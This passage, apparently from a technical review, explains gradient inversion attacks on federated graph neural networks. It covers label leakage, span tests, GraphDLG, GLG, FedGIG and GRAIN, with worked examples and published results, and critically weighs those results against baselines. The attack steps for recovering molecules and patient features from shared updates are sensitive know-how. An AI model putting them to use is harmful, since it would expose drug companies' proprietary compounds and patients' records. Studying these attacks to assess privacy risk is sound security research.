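For molecules and brain maps, the final linear layer receives the pooled vector, which Wei and colleagues recover by the same division. In the toy ethanol model, the three atoms end with the values 0.17, 0.34 and 0.42, and the pooled value is 0.92. If the error is 0.5, the weight gradient is 0.46 and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the attacker the total, 0.92, but not the three atoms' values.

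A real pooled vector might have 300 entries, each a total over all atoms. Someone who suspects a company is working on a particular compound can run that compound through the shared model and compare the resulting vector with the one calculated from the gradient. If they differ, the gradient came from another molecule. If all 300 entries agree, the gradient almost certainly came from that compound or from one of the few that the model cannot distinguish from it. Finding an unknown compound is harder. Wei and colleagues train a second network to guess the adjacency matrix from the pooled vector.

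The label leaks at the same layer. With cross-entropy loss and one output per class, the error for each wrong class is the probability the model gave it, which is positive. The error for the correct class is its predicted probability minus 1, which is negative, so the one negative sign identifies the label. Sinha and colleagues rely on this to treat labels as known, following earlier work on images.

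An attacker can also recover a measured value, such as a boiling point, from the gradient of a single molecule. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and measured boiling points. The attacker puts the recovered pooled vector through the last layer, whose weights are known, and gets the model's prediction, say 340 kelvin. The bias gradient is twice the difference between prediction and measurement, so if it is −22, the measured boiling point is 351 kelvin. The attacker now has the exact experimental result without knowing the molecule's structure. For a drug company, that result may be as sensitive as the compound itself.

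### From a known structure to the node features

Behind the pooled vector are the graph layers, where structure and features are entangled. Wei and colleagues prove that an attacker who has the structure can work backwards to the features, one layer at a time. Their rule for graph layer i is:

∇Wᵢ = Hᵢ₋₁ᵀ rᵢ

The table rᵢ has one row per node. For the last graph layer, number l, it is

r_l = Âᵀ (Mᵀ e V ⊙ σ′_l)

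and for every earlier layer it is

rᵢ = Âᵀ (rᵢ₊₁ Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ ⊙ σ′ᵢ)

The raised T swaps a table's rows and columns, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the attacker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| ∇Wᵢ | Gradient of the weights in graph layer i | The update |
| Wᵢ and V | Weights of graph layer i and of the final linear layer | The shared model |
| e | Errors at the model's outputs | The final layer's bias gradient |
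| M | The pooling step: a row of 1s if the model adds up the nodes | The model's design |
| Â | Scaled adjacency matrix with self-connections | An earlier guess or estimate |
| Hᵢ₋₁ | Numbers that enter graph layer i; H₀ is the node features | Solving the equation |
| σ′ᵢ | 1 where layer i's output is positive, 0 elsewhere | Hᵢ, once the attacker has solved for it |

The attacker starts at the last graph layer, calculates r_l and solves the equation for that layer's inputs. These inputs show which outputs of the previous layer were positive, so the attacker can calculate the next r and solve again. The last step gives H₀, the atoms' features. Any wrong edge in Â affects every step.

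Each equation has a single solution only if the rows of rᵢ are independent, which is impossible when the graph has more nodes than the layer has outputs. The layers in Wei and colleagues' standard set-up have 16 outputs, and the average molecule in Tox21 has more than 16 atoms.

A more serious difficulty arises at the start, because the attacker needs each atom's final numbers to calculate σ′_l, and the last layer revealed only their total. Wei and colleagues fill σ′_l with 1s and acknowledge that this may introduce some error. The effect is large when the model pools by adding or averaging, because such pooling treats all atoms alike. Mᵀ e V then has the same row for every atom, and only σ′_l could make the rows differ. With σ′_l set to all 1s, the rows of r_l are multiples of each other, and the equation determines only one weighted total of the atoms' numbers. For ethanol, that total is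 0.91 times the end carbon's row plus 1.15 times the middle carbon's plus 0.91 times the oxygen's.

Infinitely many sets of rows have the same total. A solver that returns the smallest solution would give every atom the same row, differing only in scale, and the problem would carry over to the earlier layers. The theorem is exact, but with this approximation the calculation yields something closer to a molecule's typical atom than to its individual atoms.

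### Testing candidate atoms one at a time

Drencheva and colleagues avoid the problem by testing guesses. Their method extends a result for language models, where the attacker checks words from a known vocabulary. The method suits atoms well because the list of possible atoms is also known.

The test relies on the fact that each column of a layer's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the nodes' vectors, with weights determined by the errors. For the two earlier records, (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), and the errors given there for two outputs, the gradient's columns are (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Scaling and adding these columns can produce exactly those vectors (a, b, c) in which a = b + 2c. This set, called the span of the columns, is a plane in three-dimensional space, and both records lie in it.

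An attacker who has only the columns can use this test to check candidate records. The vector (1, 0, 1) fails because 0 + 2 is not 1, so it was not a record. The vector (3, 1, 1) was not a record either, but it passes because it is the sum of the two records. The test cannot exclude such sums when they look like valid records.

Wrong candidates pass less often when the space has many more dimensions than the graph has nodes. In a layer that handles 300 numbers per atom, 18 atoms span at most 18 of the 300 dimensions, so a wrong candidate is very unlikely to fall inside the span. If the graph has at least as many nodes as the layer is wide, the span can fill the whole space, and then every candidate passes. The theorem therefore requires fewer nodes than the layer's width. Because computers round their results, Drencheva and colleagues measure each candidate's distance from the span and accept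 the candidate if that distance is below a small threshold.

The same test can check pieces of structure. An atom's input to the second graph layer depends only on that atom and its direct neighbours. An attacker can therefore guess that ethanol's oxygen is attached to a carbon with two bonds, calculate the first layer's output for the oxygen, and test the result against the second layer's gradient. Later layers allow tests of larger neighbourhoods. The GCN scaling depends on how many bonds each neighbour has, but the atom features in these experiments already include that number.

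Passing the test does not show how often a piece occurs in the molecule or how the pieces fit together, so Drencheva and colleagues have to search for an arrangement whose complete gradient matches the one they observed.

### When a true atom fails the test

A true atom can fail the span test if its contribution to the gradient can't be separated from the other atoms'. The exact condition depends on another table of errors, in which each node's row records how the loss responds to that node's numbers after the layer multiplies them by its weights but before it combines neighbours. Drencheva and colleagues prove that, in a graph with fewer nodes than the layer's width, a node's vector lies in the span exactly when its row in this table is not a linear combination of the other rows.

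For a GCN, the condition depends mostly on the adjacency matrix. If the errors after combining neighbours are independent, a node meets the condition exactly when its row of the scaled adjacency matrix is not a linear combination of the other rows. If no row is such a combination, the matrix has full rank and every node meets the condition.

Ethanol's matrix with self-connections has full rank:

| | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
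|---|---|---|---|
| End carbon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Because the matrix has a non-zero determinant (−1), its rows are independent and its rank is 3. The GCN scaling multiplies rows and columns by non-zero numbers, so it does not change the rank. Without self-connections, the rows for the end carbon and the oxygen would be identical, and the rank would be 2. The self-connections therefore make all of ethanol's atoms detectable.

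A ring of six atoms is different. With self-connections, each atom's row has a 1 for itself and for the atom on either side:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atom 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Atom 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atom 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Atom 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atom 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Atom 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the rows of two opposite atoms always gives a row of six 1s. The row for atom 5 is therefore the sum of rows 1 and 4 minus row 2, and the row for atom 6 is the sum of rows 1 and 4 minus row 3. The rank is 4, but under the condition above none of the six atoms would pass, because every row appears in one of these relations.

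This conclusion does not apply to benzene, a six-atom ring, because the proof assumes that the nodes' features are independent, and benzene's six carbons have identical features. Every column of the first layer's gradient is therefore a multiple of the same vector, which passes as long as the gradient is not zero. The attacker learns that the molecule consists of aromatic carbons with one hydrogen each, but not that there are six of them. More generally, when features repeat, an independent row is still enough for an atom to pass but no longer necessary. Drencheva and colleagues add that false candidates may also pass in this case.

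Most drug molecules have rings with other groups attached and fall between these examples. Drencheva and colleagues checked the condition by calculation for the molecules in three public collections. The matrix often lacked full rank, but most atoms still met the condition, and the share that did was higher in larger molecules. By this test, larger molecules are therefore no better protected, although they take longer to reassemble.

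A GAT gives less protection than a GCN because its learned weights tend to break the regularities that make rows dependent. In tests on a citation network, Drencheva and colleagues found that the table of errors almost always had full rank, so nearly every node could be detected.

### From one exact gradient to a real update

The most precise of these results require the exact gradient of one record or one graph. Under FedSGD, the larger drug company in the earlier example averages the gradients of 8,000 molecules. Dividing the last layer's gradients then gives a mixture of 8,000 pooled vectors, and the signs of the errors no longer identify any one molecule's label.

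The span test can still work when a gradient is averaged over several molecules, because together they are mathematically one graph with disconnected parts. The limit depends on the total number of atoms. Sixteen molecules of 18 atoms have 288 atoms in total, which is below a width of 300. Fifty such molecules have 900, and their vectors could fill the whole space. At the first layer, the test may work on larger batches, since atoms with identical features add nothing to the span, but a pass then shows only that an atom with those features occurs somewhere in the batch.

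Under FedAvg, the inputs to the deeper layers change with each local step, so the formulas for those layers no longer hold exactly for the net change that a client sends. The atom features that enter the first layer stay the same, so if the client takes plain gradient steps, the net change in that layer's weights is still a combination of those features, however many steps there were. Local training therefore hides how a molecule's atoms are arranged better than it hides which kinds of atom the molecule contains.

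Even an exact gradient from a single molecule can fit more than one structure. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Each has two carbons with one hydrogen and eight carbons with two, and each kind of carbon has the same kinds of neighbours in both molecules. If the atom features contain nothing about ring size or three-dimensional shape, a GCN or GAT computes the same numbers for both molecules, so with the same label they produce the same gradient. An attacker would need outside knowledge to choose between them, such as which one the company is more likely to make. Adding ring size to the atom features would let both the model and the attacker distinguish the two molecules.

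## Experiments that estimate a graph from its gradient

Exact calculation depends on conditions that many real updates do not meet, so most attacks on graph models search for the graph instead. The attacker starts with a made-up graph, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the graph until that gradient matches the one the institution sent. Researchers developed this method on images and text, where it worked well. Its results on graphs are harder to interpret because the attacks also use general knowledge of what molecules or networks look like, which can produce a good score even without the gradient.

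### Guessing a record and correcting the guess

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method, which researchers now call gradient matching. The attacker fills in a made-up record and label with random numbers, runs them through the shared model and computes the gradient. The distance between this gradient, ∇W′, and the client's gradient, ∇W, is

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

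which means subtracting the two lists entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. The attacker works out how D would respond to a small change in each number of the made-up record, moves every number in the direction that lowers D, and repeats. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the data.

In a model with one input x, a weight of 1, a known label of 1 and a squared loss, the gradient for the weight is 2(x − 1)x, so a client whose true input is 3 sends 12. An attacker who first guesses 2 gets a gradient of 4 and raises the guess to bring the gradient closer to 12, reaching it at 3. An attacker who first guesses −1 also gets 4, but lowers the guess and stops at −2, which also gives 12. If the model also had a bias, currently 0, its gradient would be 4 for the true input and −6 for the false one, so the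 attacker could tell them apart. Real models have thousands of weights, which rules out most false matches, but the search can still stop at a wrong guess that no small change improves.

Zhu and colleagues recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel, and recovered three sentences from a language model's gradients nearly word for word in about 30 steps. Words are discrete, so the attacker adjusts the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model and picks the closest real word at the end. The method needs a model that can be differentiated twice, so for the image tests Zhu and colleagues replaced the usual activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with a smooth one. In *iDLG* (2020), the attacker first gets the label from the signs of the last layer's gradients, then searches only for the input.

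Batches slowed the search. Zhu and colleagues suspected the order of the records was the cause, since a batch of eight has 40,320 possible orders that all give the same gradient. They avoided this problem by adjusting one record at a time.

### Why graphs are a harder target

An attacker can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps, but each entry in an adjacency matrix must be 0 or 1. Attacks usually get around this by letting the entries take any value during the search. *FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied plain gradient matching to molecules in this way and measured an accuracy of 0.000 for the adjacency matrix, because none of its entries came out as a correct 0 or 1. This measure is strict, since an entry of 0.98 counts as wrong. Rounding the finished matrix raised accuracy to between 0.55 and 0.65, but the result contained many bonds that were not in the original molecules.

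Those extra bonds matter because real graphs are sparse. A molecule with 18 atoms has 153 pairs of atoms but only about 20 bonds, and the distance D has no term that favours guesses with few bonds.

Errors in the estimated edges and features can also cancel out. In the earlier patient network, a blended value of 0.41 meant that exactly one neighbour had diabetes. If the search allows features to take any value, two neighbours with a diabetes value of 0.5 each fit equally well, as does a guess with an extra neighbour and smaller feature values.

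The numbering of the nodes also makes reconstruction difficult. Eighteen atoms can be listed in about 6.4 quadrillion orders, and a model that adds up the atoms' rows produces the same gradient for every order. Zhu and colleagues met the same difficulty with batches, but here it occurs within a single record and on a much larger scale.

### Assuming that linked nodes are alike

Sinha and colleagues address sparsity and compensation with an attack called GLG, which minimises

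1 − cos(∇W′, ∇W) + α Σ ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖² + β‖A‖²

The first term is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their size. The second term sums over linked pairs of nodes and is small when linked nodes have similar features. In it, x stands for a node's features and d for its number of links. The last term adds up the squared entries of the guessed adjacency matrix, which favours fewer edges. Sinha and colleagues set α to 10⁻⁹ and β to 10⁻⁷, so the last two terms probably influence the guess only once the gradients nearly agree. After every step, the attacker sets any matrix entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1. At the end, the attacker treats each entry as the probability of an edge.

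Sinha and colleagues vary what the attacker knows at the start, so their study is useful for judging a federation whose members may already share some patients. Their main tests use neighbourhoods extending three links from a random node in two networks, one of Facebook pages and one of GitHub developers. The models have two graph layers with untrained weights and represent each node with 100 numbers. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

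Two measures need explaining. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a randomly chosen linked pair than to a randomly chosen unlinked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The feature error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true features, so an attacker who answers with all zeros scores exactly 1. For models that make one prediction per graph, the results were:

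| What the attacker already has | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Node features | Edges: AUC 0.93–0.95 | Edges: AUC 1.00 |
| Edges | Feature error 0.59–0.61 | Feature error 0.15–0.18 |
| Neither | Edges: AUC 0.92–0.93; feature error 0.60–0.61 | Edges: AUC 0.89–0.92; feature error 0.58–0.62 |

An attacker with no prior knowledge of the graph therefore found most of the edges but got the features badly wrong. Plain gradient matching did much worse on edges when the features were known, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.53, but it reached 0.88 on the GitHub data with a GCN when the attacker had no prior knowledge. Extra knowledge should not make an attack worse, so the baseline may have been unstable or poorly tuned.

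The target model also made the attack easier than usual. As Sinha and colleagues define it, the final layer receives all the nodes' rows joined end to end, while a typical molecular model first pools the rows by adding or averaging them. Dividing the final layer's gradients would therefore give the attacker each node's values, not only their total. The design also fixes the number and order of the nodes. The edge scores may not carry over to a model that pools.

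The results for models that make a prediction about one node, the usual arrangement for patient networks, closely match the earlier arithmetic. An error above 1 is worse than guessing zero for every feature. The feature error was below 0.005 on every dataset for GraphSAGE, whose gradient contains the target node's own features. For a GCN, which blends the target's features with those of its neighbours, the average error ranged from 0.54 on artificial graphs to 4.28 on a citation network.

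Sinha and colleagues also gave the attacker a separate gradient for every node in the neighbourhood. Even with a GCN and no prior knowledge, the attacker found edges with an AUC of 0.97 on Facebook and 0.99 on GitHub. A hospital that averages over its patients would not send gradients in this form. Without the two extra terms, the AUC fell only slightly, to 0.95 and 0.94, but the share of predicted edges that were real dropped from 0.75 to 0.65 on Facebook and from 0.83 to 0.72 on GitHub.

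The assumption that linked nodes are alike fits some institutions' graphs much better than others. It holds by construction in a patient similarity network, which links patients because they are similar. In a molecule, carbon often bonds to oxygen or nitrogen, so the smoothness term would push the attacker's estimate slightly away from the right answer. Larger batches may not protect hospitals much. Sinha and colleagues report accurate recovery from batches of 50, though the attacker sought only node features and, in the tests on whole graphs, already knew the edges.

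### Forcing the guess to look like a molecule

Xiao and colleagues build the missing constraints directly into the search. Their attack, FedGIG, repeatedly cleans up the guessed adjacency matrix:

1. It removes links from an atom to itself and averages the matrix with its mirror image, so that a bond from atom 3 to atom 7 is also a bond from 7 to 3.
2. It converts the entries to values between 0 and 1 and keeps only the strongest few for each atom. The number it keeps shrinks during the search to a limit of four or five.
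3. It turns entries of at least 0.5 into 1 and the rest into 0, and adds a penalty for every remaining bond.

At the end of the attack, a second neural network corrects the cleaned-up guess by filling in common pieces such as rings and chains. Xiao and colleagues train this network on other molecules by hiding some of their bonds and having it predict the complete adjacency matrix.

Xiao and colleagues tested FedGIG on 50 random molecules from each of five public collections and trained the second network on all the other molecules in the same collection. The model under attack was a two-layer GCN, and each search ran for 1,000 steps. Accuracy, the share of correct matrix entries, ranged from 0.89 on Tox21 to 0.94 on FreeSolv, a collection for predicting how readily substances dissolve in water. AUC was lower, from 0.66 to 0.76. They also report the Jaccard score, which divides the number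 of bonds that appear in both the guess and the true molecule by the number that appear in either. The scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.56. If the guess has as many bonds as the true molecule, a score of 0.45 means that about six in ten of the guessed bonds are right.

When the attack was run without its clean-up step, accuracy was again 0.000. Removing only the network that fills in common pieces lowered accuracy from 0.936 to 0.821 and AUC from 0.68 to 0.60. A good part of the result therefore depends on having other molecules from the same collection, which a rival drug company might have only for well-explored families of compounds.

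Xiao and colleagues tried many values for the limit on bonds per atom and the other settings, and kept those that gave the best accuracy. A real attacker doesn't have the true graphs needed to measure accuracy, but could probably find similar settings by tuning on public molecules.

### Learning the structure from other graphs

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Data Leakage in Federated Graph Learning* (2024), by Chen, Ma and colleagues, presented an earlier attack. According to Wei and colleagues, the attacker uses gradient matching to find a vector for each node, scores each pair of nodes by the similarity of their vectors, and uses another neural network to generate the features. Wei and colleagues tested a version of the attack on five datasets. Its AUC for recovering the graph structure was 0.48 or 0.49 on each, slightly worse than chance.

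Similarity between atoms is a poor predictor of chemical bonds. The attack's formula gives any two atoms with identical rows a score of at least 0.5. Benzene's six carbons are alike, so the attack would count all 15 pairs as bonded, although only six are. The network FedGIG uses to fill in pieces of the graph applies the same formula in its last step, so it may make similar errors on symmetrical molecules.

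GraphDLG, Wei and colleagues' own attack, starts from the graph's pooled vector and does not use gradient matching. The attacker gets this vector by dividing the final layer's gradients, and a neural network called a decoder turns it into an adjacency matrix. To train the decoder, the attacker runs auxiliary graphs with known structures through the shared model, and the decoder learns to predict each graph's structure from its pooled vector. The attacker then applies the decoder to the victim's vector and uses the recursive rule to work back to the node features.

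Auxiliary graphs may differ from the victim's, so Wei and colleagues add a term to the decoder's training that measures the gap between the average pooled vectors of the two groups. The gains they report are mostly small. For example, the AUC on MUTAG rose from 0.857 to 0.859 when the auxiliary data was AIDS, a collection of compounds tested against HIV. It is also unclear how the term could help, because they describe the graph layers as fixed, and if so, nothing the decoder learns can change the gap.

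They tested GraphDLG on three collections of molecules and two of protein graphs, removed duplicate graphs, and split each collection so that the attacker's half had a different mix of labels from the victim's. GraphDLG's AUC for structure was 0.90 on MUTAG, 0.89 on PTC_MR (another toxicity collection), 0.77 on AIDS and 0.66 on both protein collections. The other attacks scored between 0.47 and 0.57. However, those that work by repeatedly adjusting a guess ran for at most 100 steps, a tenth of what Xiao and colleagues allowed, so some may not have finished.

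### What an empty graph would score

Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues compare their accuracy with that of an attacker who predicts no edges, but the published tables allow a rough comparison. Wei and colleagues report the average precision of a random guesser, which should be close to the share of node pairs that are joined. For MUTAG it is 0.13, so an empty graph would be about 87% accurate. For the collections that only Xiao and colleagues used, the estimates below are based on the average size of the molecules, which is about 19 atoms in Tox21, 26 in ClinTox and 30 in NCI1, with slightly more bonds than atoms.

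| Attack and collection | Accuracy of an empty graph (estimate) | Accuracy of the attack | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGIG, MUTAG | 87% | 90.6% | 0.68 |
| FedGIG, Tox21 | 88% | 89.3% | 0.66 |
| FedGIG, ClinTox | 91% | 91.4% | 0.68 |
| FedGIG, NCI1 | 93% | 93.6% | 0.68 |
| GraphDLG, MUTAG | 87% | 93.4% | 0.90 |
| GraphDLG, PTC_MR | 83% | 91.1% | 0.89 |
| GraphDLG, AIDS | 79% | 83.2% | 0.77 |
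| GraphDLG, ENZYMES | 83% | 85.6% | 0.66 |
| GraphDLG, PROTEINS | 83% | 85.2% | 0.66 |

The estimates could be off by several points, because graph sizes vary within a collection and the random guesser's precision runs slightly high for small graphs. Even so, most of FedGIG's accuracy seems to come from the fact that molecules have few bonds. The version without the network that fills in common pieces, at 0.821, would have done better by predicting nothing. (Its AUC of 0.60 does suggest that it found some real bonds.)

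FedGIG's results on FreeSolv are harder to judge because the scores don't seem to fit the dataset. FreeSolv molecules average only about nine atoms without hydrogens, so bonds should fill about 25% of the matrix, and a graph with no bonds should be about 75% accurate, far below FedGIG's 94%. But an accuracy of 94% and a Jaccard score of 0.56 are possible together only if bonds fill no more than about 13% of the matrix. Perhaps the graphs included hydrogens, or the matrices had empty rows.

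GLG does better on this test. When plain gradient matching was guessing at random, 13% to 17% of the edges it predicted were real, so about 15% of node pairs in those networks are connected, and predicting no edges at all would be about 85% accurate. GLG was 97% accurate with a GCN and known features.

A reconstruction with high accuracy can still leave a drug company's molecule unrecognisable. For a MUTAG molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, 93.4% accuracy means that about ten of the 153 atom pairs are wrong. Moving a single bond usually gives a different compound. A competitor might still learn something from a rough outline, such as the approximate number of rings, but neither paper measures that.

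### How much the gradient contributes

The test of GraphDLG with random auxiliary graphs comes closest to separating the gradient's contribution from that of prior knowledge. Wei and colleagues replaced the MUTAG auxiliaries with graphs in which every pair of nodes had a 5% or 10% chance of an edge, and tried two kinds of random node features. Accuracy fell from 93.41% to 87.73% in all four settings, which they present as a slight loss. However, an empty graph would score almost exactly 87.73% if the adjacency matrix's diagonal is included. A decoder trained on such sparse random graphs would learn to give every pair an edge probability of around 5% or 10%, and no edges would remain after rounding at 0.5. The AUC was between 0.58 and 0.62, so the decoder still ranked real bonds a little better than chance.

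Most of the rise from about 0.6 to 0.90 therefore depends on using real graphs as auxiliary data. The decoder might learn from them how to extract information from the pooled vector, in which case the information still comes from the gradient. It might also just learn what a typical molecule looks like.

Several of Wei and colleagues' other results point towards the second explanation. The AUC on MUTAG was 0.904 in the main test and with batches of 4, 8 and 16, even though averaging over a batch should mix the pooled vectors of many molecules and make each structure harder to find. The accuracy stayed at 93.41% whether the model had two, three or four graph layers, and whether it used 16, 64 or 128 numbers per node. A decoder that ignored its input and returned the same matrix for every molecule would produce this pattern.

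One fixed matrix could score well because of how chemical files number their atoms. The numbers often follow the molecule's skeleton, so atom 5 is likely to be bonded to atom 6. Suppose a molecule has 18 atoms and 20 bonds, and 14 of the bonds join atoms with consecutive numbers. An attacker who predicts a bond between every consecutive pair makes three false predictions and misses six bonds. With nine errors in 153 pairs, the attacker is 94% accurate without using a gradient. This numbering could also explain why a decoder trained on the protein graphs in ENZYMES reached an AUC of 0.86 on MUTAG. Proteins and small molecules have little structure in common, but files for both may number neighbours consecutively, unlike random graphs.

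The numbering may also have lowered the rival attacks' scores. If an attacker recovers ethanol correctly but lists the middle carbon first, only one of the three pairs agrees with the original matrix. A search based on the gradient of a pooling model cannot find the original order. Wei and colleagues do not describe matching the atoms before scoring, so some of the rival reconstructions that scored near 0.5 could be more accurate than their scores indicate.

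It is similarly unclear whether GraphDLG recovers atom types. Its accuracy on MUTAG's atom types was 74.35% both with real auxiliary graphs and with all four kinds of random ones, even though the random ones made the estimated structure far worse. About 71% of the atoms in MUTAG are carbon, and the share in the victim's half could easily be a few points higher. The attack may be labelling every atom as carbon, which would fit the earlier finding that its approximation recovers something like a molecule's typical atom. Two examples shown by Wei and colleagues support this. GraphDLG and the attack by Chen and colleagues both get 84.21% of the atoms right on a 19-atom graph and 80% on a 30-atom graph. Two quite different methods would agree like this if both assigned the most common type to every atom.

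On the protein collections, GraphDLG identified 61% and 62% of node types, compared with 52% and 49% for the best competing methods. The gradient may help more on these collections if it reveals which node type is most common in each graph.

A simple control would help show how much of the reconstructed structure comes from the gradient. Wei and colleagues could give the decoder the pooled vector of a different molecule and score its output against the original target. If the AUC stayed near 0.90, the gradient would be contributing almost nothing to the structure, and if it fell to around 0.5, the gradient would be essential. They could also repeat the main test with the atoms of every graph randomly renumbered, matching them up before scoring, to see how much the file order matters. For FedGIG, the equivalent of the first control is to run the whole attack with another molecule's gradient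 and leave the clean-up and the trained network unchanged. GLG needs such a control less, because it uses no auxiliary graphs and its AUC barely falls without the two extra terms. Its edges must come mostly from the gradient, although the model it was tested on reveals more about the graph than the models drug companies are likely to use.

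## Exact recovery of molecules and the training conditions it needs

GRAIN, the attack by Drencheva and colleagues, avoids most of the doubts about estimated graphs. It needs no auxiliary graphs, and its main score counts a molecule only if every atom and connection is right, regardless of the order in which the attacker lists them. With a GCN, it recovered 68% of the Tox21 molecules tested. But each gradient came from a single molecule, whereas a drug company would normally train on many at once.

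### Building a molecule from its gradient

GRAIN relies on the span test, which uses a layer's gradient to check whether a candidate vector could have been among the layer's inputs. The attacker first looks for single atoms. Combining every permitted value of all eight atom features would give too many candidates, so Drencheva and colleagues add one feature at a time, starting with the atom type and the number of bonds, and discard candidates that fail the test as they go.

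For ethanol, only carbon and oxygen pass as atom types. When the attacker adds the number of bonds, the three real combinations pass, along with a false one, an oxygen with two bonds. The false one passes because it equals the one-bond oxygen plus the two-bond carbon minus the one-bond carbon. Once the attacker adds the hydrogen counts, that sum has a 1 in two of the hydrogen slots and a −1 in a third, which no atom can have. This rules out the false combination and leaves only ethanol's three real atoms.

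The attacker next works out each atom's neighbours. The end carbon and the oxygen each have one bond, so each could have any of the three atom kinds as its neighbour. The middle carbon has two bonds, which allows six pairs. The attacker runs all 12 possible neighbourhoods through the first layer and tests each central atom's result against the second layer's gradient. Normally only the three true neighbourhoods pass. This depends on the layer replacing negative values with zero. Without that step, all 12 results would be combinations of the three true ones, so all 12 would pass.

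The attacker then joins neighbourhoods where an atom still lacks a neighbour. In ethanol, the end carbon's neighbourhood contains the middle carbon, which should have two neighbours but so far has one. The middle carbon's neighbourhood supplies the missing oxygen, which completes the molecule. In a two-layer network, the attacker can test these larger pieces against the gradient of the first linear layer after the graph layers. This test works only if that layer processes each atom separately, because if the model pools the atoms first, the layer receives only their total.

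Larger molecules need a longer search. The attacker uses depth-first search, picking an atom that lacks a neighbour, attaching a piece that fits and continuing from there. If the result is wrong, the attacker goes back to the last choice and tries another piece. To close a ring, the attacker merges two atoms with identical features. The attacker first tries pieces that fit well with the other surviving pieces, which shortens the search.

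### How the attacker knows the result is right

Once every atom has its full number of neighbours, the attacker computes the gradient the finished molecule would produce under each possible label and compares each one with the client's gradient. A match confirms both the structure and the label, because a wrong molecule is very unlikely to reproduce all of the gradient's many thousands of entries. The exceptions are molecules that the model cannot distinguish from each other, such as decalin and bicyclopentyl.

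If no finished molecule matches, GRAIN returns the closest one, and the attacker can see from the remaining difference that it is wrong. So an attacker who recovers 68 molecules out of 100 also knows which 68 are correct, which is much more useful to a competitor than 100 structures with errors in an unidentified third of them.

### Results by collection and size

Drencheva and colleagues tested GRAIN on Tox21, on ClinTox (approved drugs and drugs that failed trials because of toxicity) and on BBBP (compounds tested for whether they pass from the blood into the brain). The models had two graph layers.

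| Molecules and model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| Tox21, GCN | 68% |
| Tox21, GAT | 75% |
| Tox21, pre-trained GCN | 49% |
| ClinTox, GCN | 36% |
| BBBP, GCN | 38% |
| All three collections, GCN, up to 15 atoms | 82% |
| All three collections, GCN, 16 to 25 atoms | 44% |
| All three collections, GCN, 26 atoms or more | 5% |

Plain gradient matching recovered 1% of the Tox21 molecules with a GCN and 2% with a GAT, and did no better when the attacker had the true adjacency matrix. GRAIN's results changed little with the model's design; its exact recovery rate on Tox21 was 63% with three graph layers and 64% with four.

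Aspirin has 13 non-hydrogen atoms, ibuprofen 15 and zidovudine 19. Many newer drugs are larger. Erlotinib and imatinib, cancer drugs that block kinases, have 29 and 37. The ClinTox molecules average about 26, so the 36% for that collection is probably a better guide to a drug company's compounds than the 68% for Tox21. For a company that works mainly on large kinase drugs, the 5% may be closer still.

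That 5% partly reflects a time limit. Drencheva and colleagues stopped assembling each molecule after 15 minutes, and they attribute the decline on large molecules to this limit. A competitor could let the search run for days, but how much that would help is unclear, because the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with size, especially when a molecule contains many similar atoms.

A test on Pokec, a social network, suggests that repeated node features hinder recovery more than graph size does. User profiles have 36 features and are rarely identical, so the attacker can treat two nodes with the same features as the same person. With a GAT, GRAIN exactly recovered 17 of 20 groups of 25 to 30 users, and 3 of 20 groups of 50 to 60. Patients with long and varied records may be similarly easy to place in a reconstructed graph.

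An incomplete reconstruction can also be informative. Three experts in chemistry and graph theory scored 120 reconstructions from 0 to 10 for their similarity to the original molecule, without being told which attack had produced them. GRAIN's reconstructions averaged about 7, and those from gradient matching averaged less than 1. The experts often scored GRAIN's partial results higher than the automatic measure did. The exact recovery rate may therefore understate the loss if a competitor mainly wants to identify a family of compounds.

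### Bond types and three-dimensional shape

GRAIN recovers which atoms share a bond but not whether the bond is single, double or triple, because the models under attack do not use bond types. A chemist could usually infer the bond types from the atom features. Carbon normally forms four bonds, counting a double bond as two, so a neutral carbon with two neighbours and one hydrogen must have one double bond. An oxygen with one neighbour, no hydrogens and no charge must be double-bonded to that neighbour.

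In a molecule without rings, this reasoning determines every bond if each atom's total is known. The chemist starts with the atoms at the ends, which have only one neighbour, and works inwards. In a ring, two patterns of alternating single and double bonds may both fit, but in aromatic rings such as benzene they are two drawings of the same molecule. Sulphur and phosphorus can form different numbers of bonds, although the atoms around them often show which number is correct.

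The three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms is harder to recover. The features include chirality, the left- or right-handed arrangement of groups around an atom. Common chemistry software defines this handedness relative to the order in which a file lists the atom's neighbours, and the attacker does not have that order. A competitor using GRAIN may therefore be unable to determine which mirror-image form the molecule has. This matters when only one form works as a drug, but the competitor could make and test both.

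### What GRAIN assumes about the data and the model

The attacker has to list the possible atoms, so the features must take a limited set of values. The graph must also have fewer nodes than the layers have outputs. Molecules meet these conditions more often than medical graphs do:

| Condition | Molecules | Medical graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a limited set of values | Usually | Diagnosis codes, but not most test results |
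| Feature format known to the attacker | Yes, if the attacker runs the server | Yes, if the attacker runs the server |
| Number of neighbours among the features | Common | Depends on the model |
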